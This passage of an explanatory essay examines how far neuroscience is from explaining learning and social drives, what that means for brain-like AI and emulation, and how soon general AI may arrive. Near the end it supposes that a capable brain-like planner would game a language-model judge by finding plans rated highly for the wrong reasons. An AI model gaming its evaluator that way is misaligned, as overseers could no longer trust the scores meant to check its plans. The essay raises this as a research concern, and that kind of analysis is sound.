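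Social drives would be much harder to remove cleanly. The chemist's wish for respect has shaped which problems she chooses, whom she trusts and how she explains her work. Silencing the cells that first gave her that wish wouldn't erase the habits it formed over decades. Sandberg and Bostrom also describe an emulation that would behave and learn like a typical member of a species without copying any particular individual. A human version would lack the chemist's personal goals but would presumably still have the drives that people share.

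Some people want emulations because these would keep human motives. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a faithful copy of a person as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI", meaning a generally intelligent machine whose values are close enough to ours. It argues against the research on other grounds, but it also warns that the copied person would be very powerful, cut off from the rest of humanity and able to alter their own mind.

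Editing the copy's motivations would weaken the reason for trusting it. The chemist's friends know roughly how she behaves when she is afraid, ambitious or sorry for someone, but not how she would behave if she kept her ambition and lost her fear and pity. People with psychopathy, who tend to feel less fear and pity, give some reason to worry.

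## What the gaps in neuroscience imply for how soon

Emulation mostly requires measuring a brain, whereas the machines that Hawkins and Byrnes have in mind require understanding how one works. Neuroscientists still lack at least four pieces of that understanding. They don't know how the cortex determines which connections to change when it learns, or whether all parts of it learn the same way. They know only roughly how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute drives, and they know even less about how a social drive comes to apply to something a person has learned about, such as a colleague's opinion.

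### How the cortex learns from a mistake

Suppose a tennis player hits a serve into the net. A vast number of synapses took part, and some should change. Working out which ones, and by how much, is the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which calculates how much a small change in each connection would alter the error.

In a very small network, a signal of 1 passes through a connection of strength *a* = 0.5 and then through another of strength *b* = 2, so the output is 1. The right answer was 1.5. If the error is half the squared difference, its slopes are:

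slope for *b* = (output − target) × signal reaching *b* = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25

slope for *a* = (output − target) × *b* × signal reaching *a* = −0.5 × 2 × 1 = −1

Both slopes are negative, so training strengthens both connections and changes *a* four times as much as *b*. The sum for *a* includes the strength of *b*. Software can look that up, but a synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse further along the path.

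For this and other reasons, many neuroscientists doubt that the cortex uses backpropagation in its textbook form. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can still learn if its errors travel back through fixed random connections, which removes the need to know *b*. The method did much worse in later tests on harder images.

The cortex can apparently send different corrections to different neurons, as backpropagation does. Some of the best evidence from living brains comes from a 2023 preprint by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues, who trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two small groups of neurons in the cortex. The researchers made activity in one group turn the pattern towards the target and activity in the other turn it away, so they knew which way each neuron ought to change. Signals in the neurons' outer branches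 had opposite signs in the two groups. The experiment doesn't show how the cortex calculates these corrections.

Learning from reward is better understood, because the activity of some dopamine neurons closely resembles the prediction errors in reinforcement learning. But dopamine reaches many neurons at once, so it can't by itself give each one its own correction. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) calls the exact mechanisms of flexible learning "still elusive". It models an agent in a small grid world that organises its memories using only information available at each connection.

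Models built closely on biology can learn simple tasks. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes one from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook that learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories. It improved about as erratically as laboratory animals do, without being trained on animal data. That is a good sign for the model's circuits, but sorting dots is easy, and many learning rules could do it.

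### One learning method or many?

Hawkins gives several reasons for accepting Mountcastle's proposal that the whole cortex does the same basic job. The cortex looks much the same everywhere. It also grew enormously over a few million years of human evolution, which was enough time to copy a working circuit but probably too little to invent many new ones. And people can write software and make ice cream, which no ancestor evolved to do.

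The most striking evidence comes from animals and people whose cortex receives unusual input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets treated lights detected through this route as lights, not sounds. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

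In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic cases of this kind and argued that the areas had mostly strengthened abilities they already had, rather than taking on new ones. The cortex also varies more than the word "uniform" suggests. The first visual area is much more densely packed with neurons than most others, the motor cortex almost lacks one of the usual layers, and a well-known map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas.

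The evidence seems to favour a shared basic circuit with local adjustments. This would still help engineers a great deal, since they already use backpropagation to train networks with different layouts. They would have to find one learning rule and a list of settings, though the settings might take years to work out.

Even a single rule could be too complicated to work out, though Byrnes doubts it, because a method that can learn to recognise a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine must rely on simple, general principles. He gives less weight to the argument that a circuit of about 100 neurons has to be easy to understand, since tiny systems can be very hard to analyse. For example, mathematicians did not prove until 2024 how long a certain type of program with only five states can run before it stops, a question that dates from the 1960s.

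### Hunger that stops before the first bite

Hunger is probably the best-understood drive. The neurons that Luquet and colleagues destroyed in mice become active when an animal is short of food. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues found that these neurons quietened within seconds of a hungry mouse finding food, before it had taken a bite, and that tastier food had a larger effect. Researchers had expected the neurons to quieten gradually as the animal ate. A rule that calculated hunger only from the state of the body would miss the early drop, because the neurons also respond to a forecast of what the animal will eat.

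Researchers have begun to find similar circuits for social drives. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites work from Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard on circuits in the hypothalamus that make an isolated mouse seek company and interact more when it finds it. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found another circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating.

These mouse studies identify cells and show that they matter, but they fall far short of providing a formula that a programmer could copy. Nobody has found the cells that make a person care about fairness or a good reputation, if such cells exist.

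### How does a drive find its object?

People want to be popular, although the hypothalamus has no concept of popularity. Marblestone compares this to the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how symbols in a mind get connected to things in the world. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with Thought Assessors, circuits that learn to predict innate reactions.

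Voles are a useful test case because no vole is born knowing its partner. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and meadow voles generally don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a gene to give male meadow voles more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in one part of the basal ganglia, and the males began to prefer a familiar partner. Bonding looked less simple after 2023, when Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles without the usual receptor for oxytocin, which many researchers had thought essential for bonding, and the voles still paired up.

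Researchers can change whether an animal bonds, but they can't explain how its brain connects the drive to bond to one individual. Marblestone writes that testing Byrnes's answer without a better map of the brain would mean searching without knowing where to look. He thinks the work would take very large mapping projects, new research groups and more than a few years.

### Which machines need which answers?

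Not every route to general intelligence depends on solving these problems:

| Route | How the cortex assigns credit | Whether it uses one method | How the brain computes drives | How social drives attach to concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Bengio's predictor | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hawkins's artificial neocortex | Needed, unless engineers find a substitute | Very helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
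| Byrnes's brain-like learner with invented drives | Needed, unless engineers find a substitute | Very helpful | Only a few simple drives | Not needed |
| The same learner with human kindness | Needed, unless engineers find a substitute | Very helpful | Needed for social drives | Needed |
| Whole-brain emulation | Measurements of how synapses change | Not needed | Measurements | Measurements |

An emulation's builders need accurate rules for how each type of synapse changes, but they don't have to know why those rules produce learning.

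A substitute for the cortex's method might be good enough too. Aircraft designers never had to copy flapping, and backpropagation may already be better than whatever the brain does. In that case the first unknown would cause hardly any delay.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The best case for pessimism about neuroscience comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from brain research on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They chose a chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand exactly. They simulated it running three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and treated the games as its behaviour.

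They disabled the transistors one at a time, as an injury might disable part of a brain. Some were essential for one game but not for the other two. Each transistor does a small job that has nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specifically responsible for Donkey Kong. They also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to features of a picture. Another analysis successfully identified the chip's clock signal. But none of the methods revealed how the chip processes information.

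If these methods fail on 3,510 transistors that never change, neuroscientists could collect enormous amounts of data about the brain's 86 billion neurons and still not understand them.

The same experiment is rather encouraging for emulation, though. Enthusiasts made the simulation by photographing the chip under a microscope and tracing its wiring. Their copy played the games, and would have done so even if nobody had understood the design. But they knew what a transistor does, whereas the worm experiments suggest that biologists don't yet know enough about what each neuron does. A chip is also a poor model of something that learns. To build a learning machine, engineers need to find the learning rule, but they don't need to explain every circuit it produces.

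### Sceptics and the progress made without neuroscience

Some researchers think AI will need neuroscience anyway. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a National Science Foundation workshop, lists three gaps in current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, its learning produces brittle systems, and it uses too much energy and data. It proposes remedies from neuroscience, such as designing a body and its controller together. The first complaint is too strong, since *V-JEPA 2* moved cups in unfamiliar laboratories, but the one about data is fair. Even so, methods that don't draw on neuroscience might also close these gaps.

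The past decade doesn't support the sceptics' view. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program borrowed from the brain, learning from dopamine-like prediction errors and replaying old experiences, as the hippocampus seems to do. By about 2020, according to Marblestone, many AI researchers had accepted what Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that simple methods with a lot of computing power beat carefully designed ones. In October 2022, *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues) argued that faster progress in AI required investment in neuroscience. Hawkins, LeCun, Bengio and Marblestone signed it. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose design took very little from the brain.

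Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, wrote in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that recent AI achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work. His citation analysis suggests that neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, while AI mostly takes classical concepts from neuroscience. According to a commentary on The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page, however, citations may understate the influence. That could be true, since engineers rarely cite the origin of an idea everybody uses.

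*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's interview with David Sussillo, traces how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might meet again. Sussillo has worked in both fields, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. The magazine suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

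Brain-inspired research does continue to produce new methods. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* describes a planning system by Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues that takes three ideas from research on the hippocampus and related work:

1. A learned map places situations so that the direction from one to another shows which way the goal lies.
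2. The system generates possible next steps partly at random, so that it doesn't keep repeating a plan that fails.
3. It represents situations and actions as combinations of reusable parts.

The system takes a step roughly towards the goal, checks the map from its new position and chooses again. The team tested it on navigating a two-dimensional space and an abstract space with more dimensions, and on building and taking apart block shapes. It could adapt to changed problems without retraining. Maass says the work is at an early stage, and the system has a far narrower range than a large language model. It is another example of brain-inspired planning without anything like hunger, because a person supplies the goal.

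### One chip may already be fast enough

Another way to estimate a date is to ask when computers will match the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful attempt for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods multiplies three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

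| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations needed to imitate each signal's effect | 1 | 100 |
| Total operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Most of the disagreement is about the third number. If the chemistry inside each synapse does a lot of calculation, 100 operations may be too few.

Carlsmith also considered an upper limit based on the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. After weighing several methods, he thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ operations a second at under 10%.

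NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The chip alone did not give anyone a human-level mind, which is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, because he warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

Training compute doesn't explain the gap either. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first 20 years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, over 30 times as many. Either Carlsmith's figure is too low or the brain learns far more from each operation. The second explanation is plausible because, as LeCun points out, teenagers learn to drive quickly.

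We can't get a date from the compute estimate, because nobody knows how long it will take to find the brain's learning method or an equally efficient one. The estimate does suggest that the delay after that discovery might be short. Byrnes expects scaling, debugging and training to add only a couple of years once somebody has a working design.

### Forecasts and what they count

Byrnes reported in 2021 that Hawkins thought researchers were within 20 years of understanding the brain well enough to build intelligent machines on its principles. Hawkins made that guess in 2020, so he expected this understanding by about 2040. More than a quarter of that time has passed, and the published tests from Hawkins's project cover mugs, cutlery and other stationary objects.

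In January 2026, Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like machines were 5 to 25 years away, but said it might be longer or shorter and that he didn't really know. His estimate depends on his view that engineers can ignore most of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks a competent researcher might get a basic set of drives working after a couple of tries, or that the job might be extremely hard.

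Forecasts for general intelligence by any route vary even more, partly because they define it differently. On the forecasting site Metaculus, "weakly general AI" means one system that can pass a form of Turing test, do well at school mathematics and word puzzles, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A stricter Metaculus question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2026 about machines that outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate of the chance that this happens before 2100 was 80%, and the dates it gave assume that it does.

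| Forecast | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotic task | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Hawkins, 2020 | Intelligence on the neocortex's principles | By about 2040 |
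| Byrnes, January 2026 | Superintelligent brain-like AI | About 2031 to 2051 |

An older survey shows how much forecasts can depend on definitions. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, though the two milestones might seem nearly the same.

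None of these dates deserves much trust, and forecasts about brains have been even less reliable, if anything. Henry Markram said in 2009 that researchers could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years, but the European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped found, ended in 2023 without one. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviewed essays from 2014 about where neuroscience was heading and concluded that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. Such predictions can be too early or too late.

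The forecasts do undermine the claim that general intelligence is far off because we don't understand the brain. If the Metaculus dates are about right, the first generally intelligent machine will almost certainly come from a route that needs none of the four answers. The claim is much stronger for brain emulation, and for any machine meant to have human kindness because it works like a brain.

### If learning comes before kindness

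Suppose that in 2035 researchers discover how the cortex learns. Engineers could then build a machine that learns the same way and give it a simple form of curiosity and a reward for designing better solar cells. To make it care about people as most people do, they would also need to know how the brain computes social drives and attaches them to learned concepts. If finding that out took another 20 years, capable brain-like machines would exist for that long before anyone could give them human-like kindness.

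There are fairly good reasons to expect researchers to understand the brain's learning method before its social drives. The learning method may be one circuit repeated many times, while social drives probably involve many special-purpose circuits. Byrnes warns that an instinct may have survived because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499, with no simple rule behind it. Companies also have an obvious reason to want machines that learn faster, and less reason to pay for research on social drives, such as studies of loneliness in mice.

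Marblestone's work suggests one way the argument could fail. If learning depends on many of evolution's training signals, engineers can't build a capable machine until they understand a large share of the drives. They would then have much more of what they need to make it kind. But play and exploration seem more important for learning than guilt does, so engineers might still leave out the drives that matter most to other people.

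Kindness might also come from somewhere other than the hypothalamus. Language models have already learned a version of concern for others from human writing, and engineers could use one as the Judge that scores a brain-like machine's plans. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it needs no discoveries about the brain. But a capable planner would search for plans that the Judge rates highly for the wrong reasons, which is the same weakness Byrnes found in LeCun's frozen score for happiness.

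Research could also go in the opposite order. Biologists can switch specific cells in a mouse's hypothalamus on and off and see its behaviour change within minutes, while credit assignment involves small changes spread across huge numbers of synapses. Biologists might therefore understand mating and parental care in mice before they understand how a mouse learns a maze. Emulation would make the order irrelevant by copying both together, but the measurements it needs are so far behind that it seems unlikely to come first.

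Even if researchers did understand kindness in time, Marblestone cautions that what works in a human brain might not work in a machine much more intelligent than a person.

### Could AI close the gaps?

AI already helps neuroscientists trace neurons in microscope images. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are now also spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained to predict brain activity from large amounts of recorded data. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink have all released or started building such models this year. Bing Wen Brunton, whose team made the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault are debating whether a model that predicts the brain will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

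The difference matters for the four unknowns. A network could predict every response in the visual cortex without revealing how the cortex learned to respond that way, just as a recording of the chip's activity doesn't explain how the chip works. Prediction might be more useful for drives. If a network imitated a human hypothalamus accurately enough, engineers could try installing it as a machine's source of reward without understanding it. But the network would need signals like those from a human cortex as input, so somebody would have to solve the fourth unknown by working out how to translate the machine's concepts into those signals.

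Data may limit progress more than software does. One article in The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* collection argues that AI can't solve the brain without compatible data, and laboratories often record different cells in different ways. People also still have to run the experiments, and better software can't shorten the time a mouse takes to mature. Existing data cover the cortex better than the hypothalamus, which lies at the base of the brain and is harder to reach with a microscope. Unless funders pay for recordings of the deeper regions, AI may speed up research on learning more than research on kindness.
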